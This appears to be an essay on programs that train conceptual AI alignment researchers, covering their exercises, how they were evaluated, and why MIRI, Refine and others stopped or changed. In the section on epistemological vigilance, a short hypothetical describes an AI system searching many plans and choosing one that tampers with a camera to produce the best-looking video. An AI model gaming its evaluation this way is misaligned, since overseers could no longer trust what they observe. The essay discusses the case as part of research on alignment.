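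In the other exercise, participants looked for existing real-world evidence about an alignment strategy. For training by debate between AI systems, the group's example was a jury trial. Juries often reach wrong conclusions after hearing both sides, which Wentworth took as a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. That was sensible, because a debate between AI systems can have rules that courtrooms don't. Rohan also found that some strategies had no good analogy, and that the exercise was of little use without one.

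### Productive mistakes

Wentworth mostly had people practise small skills. Refine's first week was more about how to approach research in general. Participants read, debated and did exercises on several of Shimi's ideas, including "productive mistakes" and "epistemological vigilance".

Shimi explained the first idea in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. Shimi's historical examples include Copernicus, whose sun-centered model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the older model it eventually replaced.

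To apply the idea, a participant takes a proposal that looks inadequate and asks what it could lead to. Shimi borrowed this question from Paul Graham, who asks it about startups with unimpressive first products. Shimi went through several alignment agendas, explaining his doubts about each and what he thought others could use from it. He worried, for example, that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism didn't address how to learn human values and was too general to share easily, but he thought it was well suited to agents that can't fully represent the world they live in. He disagreed with ARC's constraints and with every solution it had proposed for the diamond problem, but valued the debate the problem had started.

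This is nearly the opposite of builder-breaker, in which a single counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. A researcher needs both habits, because looking only for flaws may lead her to discard a proposal's useful parts, while she may never discard anything if she looks only for promise.

Commenters pointed out that Shimi's version gives no guidance on when to stop. One suspected that many bad ideas had looked bad from the start, and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had anything in common at the time. This is a serious objection, because examples from the history of science leave out most of the failures. Another said that a failed idea in science can still succeed by solving a different problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve alignment. A third wanted some people to try to prove that alignment is impossible, and reported that Shimi was open to such arguments.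 Shimura had tried to imitate Taniyama and found it hard to make good mistakes, which suggests that the skill may be hard to teach.

### Epistemological vigilance

Shimi took the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from French philosophers and sociologists, who used it for the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's methods. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), he listed six assumptions that work in much of science and engineering but that he thought were unsafe in alignment.

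| Assumption | Where it usually works | Shimi's reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the problem has known limits | A bridge has to carry only a certain load | Nobody knows a useful limit on how capable AI will become |
| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Chemists can test a substance | The systems that worried him most didn't exist yet |
| Iteration: researchers can fail and try again | Apollo engineers kept testing parts until they stopped breaking | One failure might be a catastrophe |
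| Relaxed ergodicity: present behavior is a good guide to future behavior | Physicists can predict a gas from averages | A powerful search makes rare outcomes common |
| Closedness: researchers can study the problem in isolation | Physicists can separate one effect from others | An AI system may use details left out of the model |
| Newtonian reaction: an intervention has a straightforward effect | A pushed object moves predictably | A system blocked from one route to a goal may take another |

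The vault can illustrate the doubt about relaxed ergodicity. Suppose one plan in a million tampers with the camera. A tester who checks 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing such a plan. But a system that searches ten million plans for the best-looking video will find about ten of them, and it will choose one if tampering produces the best video.

Participants who thought an assumption held could argue for it, even if Shimi doubted it. He counted it as a failure only if they relied on the assumption without noticing. For boundedness, he would accept a solution that works without limits, evidence of a real limit, or a way to enforce one. He objected to people assuming a limit simply because it makes a proof possible.

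Wentworth's training included a physical exercise on a similar theme. He showed participants a ramp on a table and a metal ball that he would release at the top. They could ask for measurements and had to decide where on the floor to put a cup to catch the ball, in as few attempts as possible, ideally one. They found out whether they were right sooner than alignment researchers do.

### Criticize first, then propose

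In Conjecture's retrospective, Shimi named three things he would put at the start of another program:

- Participants would build a "treeory of change", a pun on "theory of change", which is an account of how someone's work will lead to the result they want. For the diamond problem, the top of the tree might be an AI system that reports tampering. Below it would be what this requires, such as a training method that selects the translator, at a cost developers will accept. A branch with nothing to support it marks a question to work on.
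- They would find as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, which is the breaker's job.
- They would take a fast tour of current research, so that they could see what others had tried.

Shimi never tried this sequence, but two of its steps would address weaknesses in other exercises. The tour would help people who, like Rohan, don't know enough proposals to play the game tree. The tree would require anyone with a strange idea to say where it fits, which would provide the test of relevance that the productive mistakes exercise lacks.

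PIBBSS also put understanding before research. Its 2022 reading group used a close-reading format called "Deep Read", which Sahil Kulshrestha suggested and led. The retreat that followed also covered epistemological vigilance. Close reading suits scholars who already have research skills and need to find out what an unfamiliar argument assumes. PIBBSS was very happy with the format, but fellows also had lectures, mentors and each other to learn from, so it's hard to say how much the reading taught them.

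### Which skill each exercise trains

Most of the exercises involve several skills, so the table gives only the main one.

| Exercise | Main skill | What a participant should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | generating ideas | an unfamiliar example and something the concept reveals about it |
| Productive mistakes | generating ideas | a part of a flawed proposal worth developing |
| Builder-breaker | criticizing | a case precise enough to defeat a proposal |
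| Epistemological vigilance | criticizing | a hidden assumption and a reason to keep or drop it |
| Close reading | criticizing | an accurate account of what an argument assumes |
| Concrete examples | formalizing | an example that meets every stated condition |
| Conjecture workshop | formalizing | assumptions, and a conclusion someone could try to prove |
| Game tree | choosing questions | an obstacle that many strategies share |
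| Hamming questions | choosing questions | a problem, with reasons to prefer it to others |
| Treeory of change | choosing questions | a missing step between the work and its goal |

Criticizing and formalizing are easier to practise in pairs, because a partner can often see whether a counterexample works or a claim is missing. A beginner's partner is less help with choosing questions, because the partner may not know which obstacles matter either. Participants depended most on Wentworth's judgment, or on published lists of difficulties, when choosing questions.

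### Did the practice improve later work?

No organizer compared the quality of participants' research before and after an exercise. Wentworth wrote that he had "no idea" how often people should repeat his exercises, or whether the skills last. He knew only that people said they got a lot out of doing them once. After the winter training, a second participant said they had struggled to finish the same exercises as Rohan. Someone else had tried one of Wentworth's optional exercises, studying the writing in famous papers by scientists such as Einstein. They found little to learn beyond obvious advice such as defining the symbols in an equation.

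An exercise at Refine had some influence on Paul Bricman's work. After the week on epistemology, Bricman adopted Tamsin Leake's word "steelmining" for deliberately looking for the productive mistakes that a research direction suggests. Bricman planned to explore about a dozen themes this way, including one that treats trained models as ecosystems adapting to a niche. This doesn't show that the exercise led to better ideas. One reader of ARC's report said that most of the report's value had been in seeing the builder-breaker method used. That is some evidence that the worked example teaches people how ARC thinks, though the reader may not have gone on to do such work.

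Wentworth didn't expect short drills to be enough. The summer training period lasted three weeks, but he thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Much of that year would go to technical study and famous unsolved problems. He had spent at least a month on each of five hard problems, which is longer in total than the whole of Refine. One was the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved it. Wentworth insisted that people practicing on such a problem must aim to solve it, not just make progress, because this forces them to look for a deep insight and test their ideas early.

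## What the programs' figures can show about teaching

Without before-and-after tests of participants' research, evidence about teaching has to come from figures that organizers collected for other reasons. Organizers asked participants whether they liked a program, asked mentors how participants did, and counted posts, jobs and, at Refine, new agendas. A reader of Conjecture's retrospective asked for statistics on other programs that train conceptual researchers, but Shimi knew of none.

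| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Participant satisfaction | whether people valued the time | whether they can do anything they couldn't do before |
| Mentor ratings | what an expert thinks after watching someone work | how good the person was on arrival, and whether another expert would agree |
| Posts and papers | whether someone finished work that others can examine | who had the idea |
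| Later jobs | whether an employer or funder wanted the person | whether the job involves conceptual work, and whether the person would have got it anyway |
| New agendas | whether someone can start a line of research | whether the agenda is any good |

### Satisfaction and ratings

AFFINE's participants, who mostly taught one another, rated how strongly they would recommend the month-long program at 9.1 out of 10. MATS participants, who worked under mentors, gave the summer 2023 program 8.9 on a similar question. The scores are too close, and the programs too different, for an organizer to tell from these ratings which way of teaching works better.

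Asking participants what they gained is more useful. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* covers a survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, in which they credited MATS with professional connections and a stronger resume more often than with direct improvements in skill. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged alumni, who probably had the most reason to praise their training. But people may remember an introduction that led to a job more easily than a gradual improvement in their reasoning. Most of these alumni also did experimental work.

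MATS mentors rate participants on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looked for the single score that best accounts for the differences between participants on all four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, this score would account for about 25 percent of the variation. In four cohorts it accounted for 60 to 69 percent. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. But participants who are good at one of these things may really be good at the others. Either way, the ratings reveal little about any one skill, such as choosing a question.

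The ratings also have no baseline. According to MATS, mentors in winter 2023–24 thought that 77 percent of the 56 participants they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 16 percent could found a new AI safety research organization. Nobody had made the same estimates when the participants arrived.

MATS also has reviewers score the research plan that each participant writes, which is closer to conceptual work because the participant has to explain why a question matters. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared these scores with the mentors' ratings. The rank correlations in three successive cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means that the two measures put people in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Each cohort had at most 100 people, so the decline could be chance, but the correlation was weak in all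 three. The plan scores also had almost no relation to later publications. Reviewers may be noticing something real that mentors overlook, or the scores may be mostly noise, and an organizer who wants to measure conceptual skill would need to know which.

### Publications and jobs

Publications are easy to count, but MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls them a "narrow outcome", and a mentor may have supplied the research question behind a paper. Publication counts also omit unpublished work, which was a large part of what PIBBSS valued in its first summer, and the three to five long-term collaborations that PIBBSS reported from that summer.

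Job figures depend heavily on who answers the survey. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs, or 46 percent, completed one. MATS found that 78 percent of them were working on alignment or control, including 29 percent who were doing alignment research independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of those who didn't answer were doing such work, to about 90 percent, if all of them were.

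Chris Clay avoided this problem by looking up the profiles of more than 600 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a preliminary estimate that about 80 percent of alumni still work in AI safety. But the estimate includes people in governance and, like MATS's figures, doesn't separate conceptual research from other work.

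### Why conceptual work is hard to grade

A count of new agendas comes closest to measuring what Refine promised, but someone has to decide which agendas are good. In 2022 two of the best-known theorists disagreed about this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) lists 43 points, most of them reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that the field of AI safety wasn't making real progress and had no "recognition function" for identifying it. He thought nearly everyone in the field chose problems on which they could appear to succeed.

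Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that other people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties. His example was ARC's report about the diamond in the vault, in which he counted at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky's list also included about half of these ten, and Christiano thought the others mattered more because they affect realistic strategies. Christiano was defending his own organization's work, but a panel grading a program's output would also have to decide which difficulties matter.

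Christiano was more hopeful about judging research in general. He said that in virtually every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it. He was discussing whether people could check research done by AI systems, but if he is right, experts should be able to grade an agenda they could not have written. Proofs are clearly easier to check than to produce, but it is less clear whether definitions are.

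One expert's opinion of a person can also change. LawrenceC collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers, and argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that first impressions mislead even top researchers. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, reports that the average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37. If the changes followed a normal curve, nearly a third of the ratings changed by more than 1.37 points. The senior researcher had first rated one of the two strongest performers "below average".

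Organizers could at least measure how much graders disagree. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post had run a hiring round in which interviewers used the same label for different qualities, which wasn't visible in the final score. The commenter suggested checking how much two people's scores for the same application differ. A program could do the same with participants' essays. If two theorists who don't know the participants rank the essays in unrelated orders, the average of their scores will be a poor measure of skill.

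An evaluator who waits five years can better judge what a participant's work is worth but will find it harder to tell what caused it. Someone grading Garrabrant's work on Goodhart's law in 2017 couldn't have known that it would catch on. But the longer an evaluator waits, the more the participant will have learned from other people.

### What a cohort of five can tell

Even if all the experts agreed that none of Refine's five participants had produced an original agenda, that would be weak evidence of how often such a program succeeds. Suppose each participant independently has the same chance p of success. The chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.45. Zero successes in five is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 percent, by the common standard of rejecting a rate only when it would produce such a bad result less than 5 percent of the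 time.

New agendas are rare, so 5 percent of participants producing one might be a good rate. At that rate, a cohort of five would produce none 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

| Participants | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 5% | Highest true rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Refine) | 77% | 45% |
| 20 (PIBBSS in 2022) | 36% | 14% |
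| 30 (AFFINE in 2026) | 21% | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% |

If a program works for one person in twenty, an organizer would need about 59 participants for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Refine would have needed twelve cohorts to reach that number. Its result counts against the hope that most participants would succeed, since at a true success rate of 50 percent, all five participants would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But the result barely distinguishes a program that never works from one that works for one person in twenty.

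Shimi would have learned little more if one of the five had produced an original agenda. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would then have run from about 0.5 to 72 percent. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because people in one cohort share a teacher and a schedule, and a mistake in either can affect all of them. Five people in one cohort therefore provide less evidence about the method than five in separate runs.

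Comparing two programs takes even more people. Suppose one program turns 5 percent of its participants into original researchers and another turns 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an evaluator would need about 435 participants in each program. No program for conceptual researchers is close to that size, so organizers will have to study more common outcomes, such as whether a participant can find a serious flaw in a proposal.

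### How a program that teaches nothing can have strong alumni

A large program with many successful alumni has a different problem. Imagine a fellowship that chooses fairly well among 400 applicants but teaches nothing to those it admits. Forty of the applicants are already strong and have an 80 percent chance of working as researchers in two years, whether or not they are admitted. The other 360 have a 10 percent chance. The fellowship admits 30 of the strong applicants and 10 of the others.

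Two years later, about 24 of the strong participants and one of the others are researchers, or 63 percent of the 40 participants. About 43 of the 360 rejected applicants, or 12 percent, are researchers. Alumni are therefore about five times as likely to be researchers as rejected applicants, and the whole difference is a selection effect.

A fairer comparison uses only applicants near the admission line. Suppose ten of the 20 lowest-scoring admitted applicants are strong, and so are ten of the 20 highest-scoring rejected applicants. About nine in each group become researchers, which correctly suggests that the fellowship had no effect. If it had helped, more of the admitted group would have become researchers.

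Data from real programs give some reason to suspect selection effects. In a MATS survey that Thomas-Walters discusses, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field. Half of the summer 2023 participants said they might otherwise have done independent research that summer, and 46 percent said they might have studied on their own (they could choose more than one answer). But MATS may still have helped them a lot, since a beginner who does research alone may learn much less than one with a mentor.

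### The comparison that nobody has published

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs in the field, including MATS and PIBBSS. None had published a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants, or published in advance which outcomes it would count. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Refine, Iliad and AFFINE weren't in the audit, but their reports don't include a comparison group either.

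The audit proposes a regression discontinuity design, a more careful version of the comparison at the admission line. An evaluator plots each applicant's later outcome against their application score. People with higher scores will probably do better even without the program, so outcomes should rise gradually with score. If the program has an effect, outcomes should also jump at the admission cutoff. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Programs already have the scores, and evaluators can find most people's jobs online. However, a program would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

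This design works best if scores near the cutoff poorly predict who will do well, and there is some evidence that they do. MATS (2026) found that application information explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A programming test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. MATS could check this only for people it admitted, who are more alike than the whole applicant pool, so applications may be more informative about everyone else.

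Most programs are too small to do this alone, so Thomas-Walters suggests combining their data. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that the comparison would never include the strongest participants. In a group of 15, the commenter expected the best three to have more impact than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program might make more difference for those near the line. Neither had data. The objection is more serious for a program like Refine than for one that trains engineers, because Refine was looking for exceptional people.

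Another commenter suggested that MATS choose participants by lottery from its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose whom to work with, and that he expected AI systems to match human abilities in only a few years. He also said MATS's most important results usually appear 6 to 18 months after a program. These are real drawbacks, but following up rejected applicants from earlier rounds would avoid them, as Thomas-Walters pointed out.

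A few of the programs have had outside evaluations. AI Safety Camp, the part-time program in which Altair had led a project, commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. They also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so those who seem to have made a leap might not have needed the camp. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

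The closest study Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 work on people who attended the movement's conferences. It used a comparison group, but a conference lasts only a few days and doesn't train anyone in research.

Even a perfect comparison of the careers of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would measure more than teaching. If those above it got more jobs, the reason might be the program's name on their resumes or the people they met there. To isolate skill, an evaluator could give both groups an unfamiliar alignment proposal, ask for the most serious case in which it fails, and have the answers graded by people who don't know who attended. This would test only the ability to criticize proposals, but that is a skill the programs try to teach.

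### Yudkowsky's doubt

Without such a test, people have drawn very different conclusions. Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic. He wrote in 2022 that he had noticed the deadly difficulties on his own, and that he had little hope for people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He did not understand the ability to notice such difficulties unprompted, and wrote, "I do not know how to train it into others." He thought it was probably related to "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and to being able to work in a field with no settled rules.

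Yudkowsky argued that reading his list couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a person would have been able to write it from scratch. Nobody else had, although he had tried very hard to find or train a replacement before his health got worse. He also doubted that funders could solve the problem by hiring famous talents from other fields, because those people had succeeded where they could quickly find out whether a result was good and might do worse without that feedback. His argument directly challenges the idea behind PIBBSS and the philosophy fellowship, though he conceded that very talented people who were interested and had done the reading had better odds than a random person.

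MIRI's revised version of the list, last updated in May 2025, leaves out the statement about training others but keeps the one about recognizing progress. The revision shortened that whole part of the text, so the omission doesn't show that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

Yudkowsky's evidence is his own long attempt to replace himself, which deserves some weight because few people have tried for so long. But his attempt has no comparison group either, and it can't show whether the skill is unteachable or he taught it badly. Christiano disputed the test. He considered Yudkowsky's list mainly rhetoric or teaching material, which other researchers had no reason to put first, so their not writing one is weak evidence about their ability. This objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't show that anyone can teach the skill.

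A course also can't produce people who pass Yudkowsky's test as he stated it, since nobody can discover a difficulty unprompted after a teacher has explained it. But he expected his list to contain mistakes, and said that finding and fixing them takes the same ability as writing the list. A program could more easily use that version of the test by asking participants to correct the list. Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments was roughly this kind of work, though he must have had the skill before he joined.

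### Better structure, or better selection?

Several organizers, including Shimi, Wentworth and those who ran AFFINE, think participants would learn more with a better structure or more time. They can point to particular participants they saw change, such as Chin at Refine. But organizers usually decided what had gone wrong after seeing the results, and then changed several things at once, as PIBBSS did in 2023.

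Testing a change in structure would be easier than testing a whole program, because it doesn't require rejecting anyone. AFFINE could admit thirty people as usual and randomly assign half to start with its planned curriculum and half to start at the whiteboards. Everyone could then look for flaws in the same unfamiliar argument. With 15 people in each group, the test would detect only a large difference, but repeating it at each seminar would add evidence.

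Kidd describes MATS's main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. On this view, a program finds people who could do the work, gives them a mentor and colleagues, and lets employers see what they can do. MIRI's hiring of Soares, who had prepared on his own, supports this view, as do the alumni who credited MATS with connections and a better resume. In a survey Kidd cited, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

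Thomas-Walters argues that a job placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got such a job otherwise and the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good. The second condition matters less for the researchers Refine wanted, because someone who starts an original agenda isn't filling a vacancy that another person could have taken.

MATS's difficulty in predicting mentors' ratings from applications doesn't refute Kidd's view, because a program can also find people by watching them work for three months. Speeding someone up can also involve teaching, as when a participant learns in one summer what would have taken a year alone. If the program only sped up learning, similar applicants who just missed admission should be behind participants after one year but have caught up after five. If it taught something that people don't learn by themselves, the gap should remain.

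## Why programs ended or changed their purpose

Refine, MIRI's workshops and MIRI's summer program have all stopped. Most of the organizers who explained why a program ended gave reasons other than participants failing to learn, and some programs stopped without a stated reason. The endings are therefore not strong evidence about whether anyone can teach conceptual research.

### Shimi's better use of his time

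Conjecture's retrospective gives three reasons why Adam Shimi didn't plan a second cohort of Refine. Properly pursuing his goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas would take more effort than he had put into the pilot. MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He also considered his epistemology team's research more fundamental and more neglected than training people.

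Only the first of these relates to Refine's score of 0 out of 5. Shimi still thought a better version was possible, but he would have had to advertise outside the usual forums, select more strictly and rebuild the teaching.

Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers. Nobody had settled what needed doing to solve alignment, or what kind of person would be best at it, and a program with this goal leaves both questions to the people it trains. He thought this could be right if there was plenty of time, because the benefits of training people compound, or even with little time, for someone who had no ideas of their own. But he had a plan, and his team's job was to work out why alignment is hard and what to do about it.

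Whether teaching is worthwhile depends on how much time is left, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher can spend a year teaching instead of doing research, with a one in five chance of producing one more researcher as good as themselves. On average, this adds a fifth of a year of research for each year that remains afterwards, so it makes up for the lost year only if more than five years remain. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years would therefore contribute more by doing their own research, even if the teaching works as well as they hope.

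Shimi had good reason to stop, since he thought he was doing a worse job of field-building than most field-builders he knew. His argument is a weaker reason for the field to stop looking for new agendas. A few months earlier, he had argued that hard discoveries tend to come from many partial attempts. His team was only one such attempt, and if nobody knows what needs doing, his earlier argument seems to favor making more.

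### Did other programs fill the gap?

Shimi understood that the MATS organizers were also trying to give participants a broader view of the field than one mentor could offer. Reaching people with very different backgrounds was the part of Refine's value that he didn't expect MATS to cover, but he thought there was some chance that PIBBSS would.

Later PIBBSS cohorts confirmed some of his views. He had started Refine partly because people outside America had no program they could attend in person, and PIBBSS soon brought its fellows together in Prague and then London. It also recruited scholars whom Refine's advertising would probably have missed, such as an expert on army ants and a law professor. But it still attracted few social scientists, and by 2024 most of its fellows were working on language models or machine learning.

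MATS grew quickly, but agent foundations remained a small part of the program, and MATS decided to favor strong experimenters. Its growth therefore did little to replace a program for people who start their own research agendas.

The programs that began in 2026 suggest that other organizers still saw a gap. AFFINE's organizers shared Shimi's doubts about relying on mentors, and two Refine participants helped with the newer programs, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel at Iliad and Linda Linsefors at AFFINE. Shimi was right that other programs would train people in conceptual alignment, but none of them took over his goal of having participants develop original agendas. Neither the Iliad Intensive nor the AFFINE seminar expects a participant to leave with one.

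### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

MIRI's changes of direction affected more programs than any other cause. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations and on helping the wider field start well, which gave it a reason to teach outsiders. In 2017 it shifted to new research directions that involved much more engineering.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained these directions as far as MIRI was willing to. They included a search for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent by design, unlike the methods behind today's neural networks. The aim was still what he called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed it could also make good use of engineers.

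In the same post, he announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. He explained why by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 4 and 9, it calculates that the square root is between 2 and 3. This controls errors but doesn't make computers any more powerful, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people developed the machine learning that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own results would resemble, and it could take years to find out.

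Soares also thought secrecy would help researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. MIRI also didn't want to spend time explaining half-finished ideas to people who probably wouldn't find them useful, because it was in a hurry.

He admitted that the policy would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with them. This was a serious drawback for MIRI, which had found several of its staff by watching them work on its open problems. He also wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to build the field. It thought that most of the work people did out of concern about AI safety was already outreach, and that its own time was better spent on research.

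The policy didn't end MIRI's training programs. Soares recommended the summer program to mathematicians interested in agent foundations and the AIRCS workshops to programmers. But AIRCS participants couldn't learn much about the research that MIRI most wanted programmers for. This may be why Arthur, the applicant who described his workshop in 2020, left with no idea what a developer would do at MIRI.

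MIRI's regular research workshops seem to have stopped around this time. The last one on MIRI's list is a weekend for interns in July 2018, four months before Soares's post. The new policy would explain this, since MIRI could no longer discuss much of its work with visitors, but that is a guess based on the dates.

### The pandemic, and a research program that failed

In December 2019, MIRI was still planning to expand. It had run eight AIRCS workshops that year and expected to run ten in 2020. It had added eight research staff in two years and hoped to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. It said that new staff and people on trial typically came from AIRCS. CFAR and MIRI had held the summer program for the fifth time that August, and MIRI was also considering a shorter version.

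The pandemic interrupted these plans within a few months. MIRI moved much of its work from Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020. AIRCS promised on its application form, *Apply*, to contact people "after the COVID situation dies down".

But the research that AIRCS recruited for was also in trouble. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new.

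In October 2021, after vaccines had become available, CFAR said the pandemic was only part of the reason AIRCS hadn't returned. The main reason was that MIRI had paid for AIRCS to find people for particular research programs, and those programs no longer existed. People at CFAR were still interested in running similar workshops if someone else would pay for them. By 2023, MIRI said on its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page that it wasn't actively planning more workshops.

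The summer program's disappearance is harder to explain. The pandemic made a two-week retreat difficult in 2020, but it doesn't explain why the program didn't return afterwards. The failure of the engineering project doesn't easily explain it either, because the program was mainly for mathematicians and MIRI kept its agent foundations team. But MIRI (2024) later said that it had made no effort to expand that team in 2021 and 2022, so it probably had less reason to run a program that helped it find theorists.

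MIRI wasn't short of money when it changed course. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, received about $6.4 million in support that year, and chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers moved into shared houses in quiet areas and unexpectedly found that they worked faster there. MIRI had already noticed that small research retreats produced unusually good conversations, and it now hoped to create a workplace that was like that every day. The shared houses gave its staff something close to a permanent workshop around the time that workshops for newcomers stopped.

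### An applicant who never heard back

The change was confusing for people trying to get in. Viktoriya, a programmer in Russia who hoped to become a researcher, applied to MIRI in February 2020 and later described the experience in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*. She took a multiple-choice test, and the company that ran it told her she had done particularly well. On the same day, Buck Shlegeris of MIRI rejected her but sent a list of tasks she could do to be reconsidered, each of which looked like about a week's work. She finished one, using time she could have spent applying elsewhere before a visa deadline.

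Two months later, Shlegeris wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. She posted about her situation in February 2021 and got some general career advice, but MIRI never told her whether it was hiring again.

Viktoriya concluded that the pandemic was mostly an excuse. MIRI had hired at least three other people in the meantime, and she suspected that by the end of February 2020 it needed new research ideas more than programmers. That date seems too early given MIRI's December 2019 hiring plans, but her guess fits the end of 2020, when MIRI had stopped treating the engineering project as its main focus.

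Another possible explanation is oversight. A former MIRI employee replied that the organization had tracked its tasks but, as far as the employee knew, had no system for noticing when applicants had been overlooked. Some public pages were also barely maintained. Viktoriya doubted that MIRI had forgotten her, because she had reminded it publicly. Either way, she had no reliable way to learn that the opportunity was probably gone. She later got into MATS, so another program filled the gap for her.

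### From research to public communication

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and it now saw more hope in governments agreeing to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss the risk. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader asked everyone to estimate the chance that AI would lead to doom.

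MIRI's earlier outreach was mainly to people who might do technical work. Its new audience was people who might regulate AI, and they didn't need training in the mathematical theory of agents.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

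In May, MIRI (2024) confirmed that it now prioritized policy, communication and technical governance research over technical alignment research. The following month, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or handling its finances while it raised its own money, but decided that separating made more sense.

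A newsletter reader commenting on *MIRI updates* asked what a pause in AI development would be for if nobody used it to do research like this. The question was fair, because MIRI's main objection was that the work would take too long, and a pause would provide more time. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that it was good this work existed, but that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. Another MIRI employee later defended the team in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency.

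The separation took up the researchers' time and left them less secure. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. More than a month after losing his job, he had no funding and had set up a page for donations. He later brought his experience to other programs as a mentor at AFFINE and MATS. But promising newcomers could no longer return to MIRI several times and then join a team of theorists, as Fallenstein had. MIRI had also discontinued its MIRIx local groups by 2024. The same changes may explain this, since the groups had existed partly to find candidates for workshops and jobs.

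### Money

A lack of money changed or prevented several programs. In 2024, PIBBSS dropped its closing retreat because of budget constraints. Its organizers also couldn't open the 2025 fellowship until they confirmed its funding, so they collected expressions of interest that might help them approach funders and mentors.

PIBBSS planned to look for funders who would support particular research directions. The Cooperative AI Fund helped fund it in 2024, and in 2025 the fellowship added a track on cooperation in AI systems. Funding for specific topics can keep a fellowship open, but it fits poorly with a program meant to bring in questions the field hasn't thought of.

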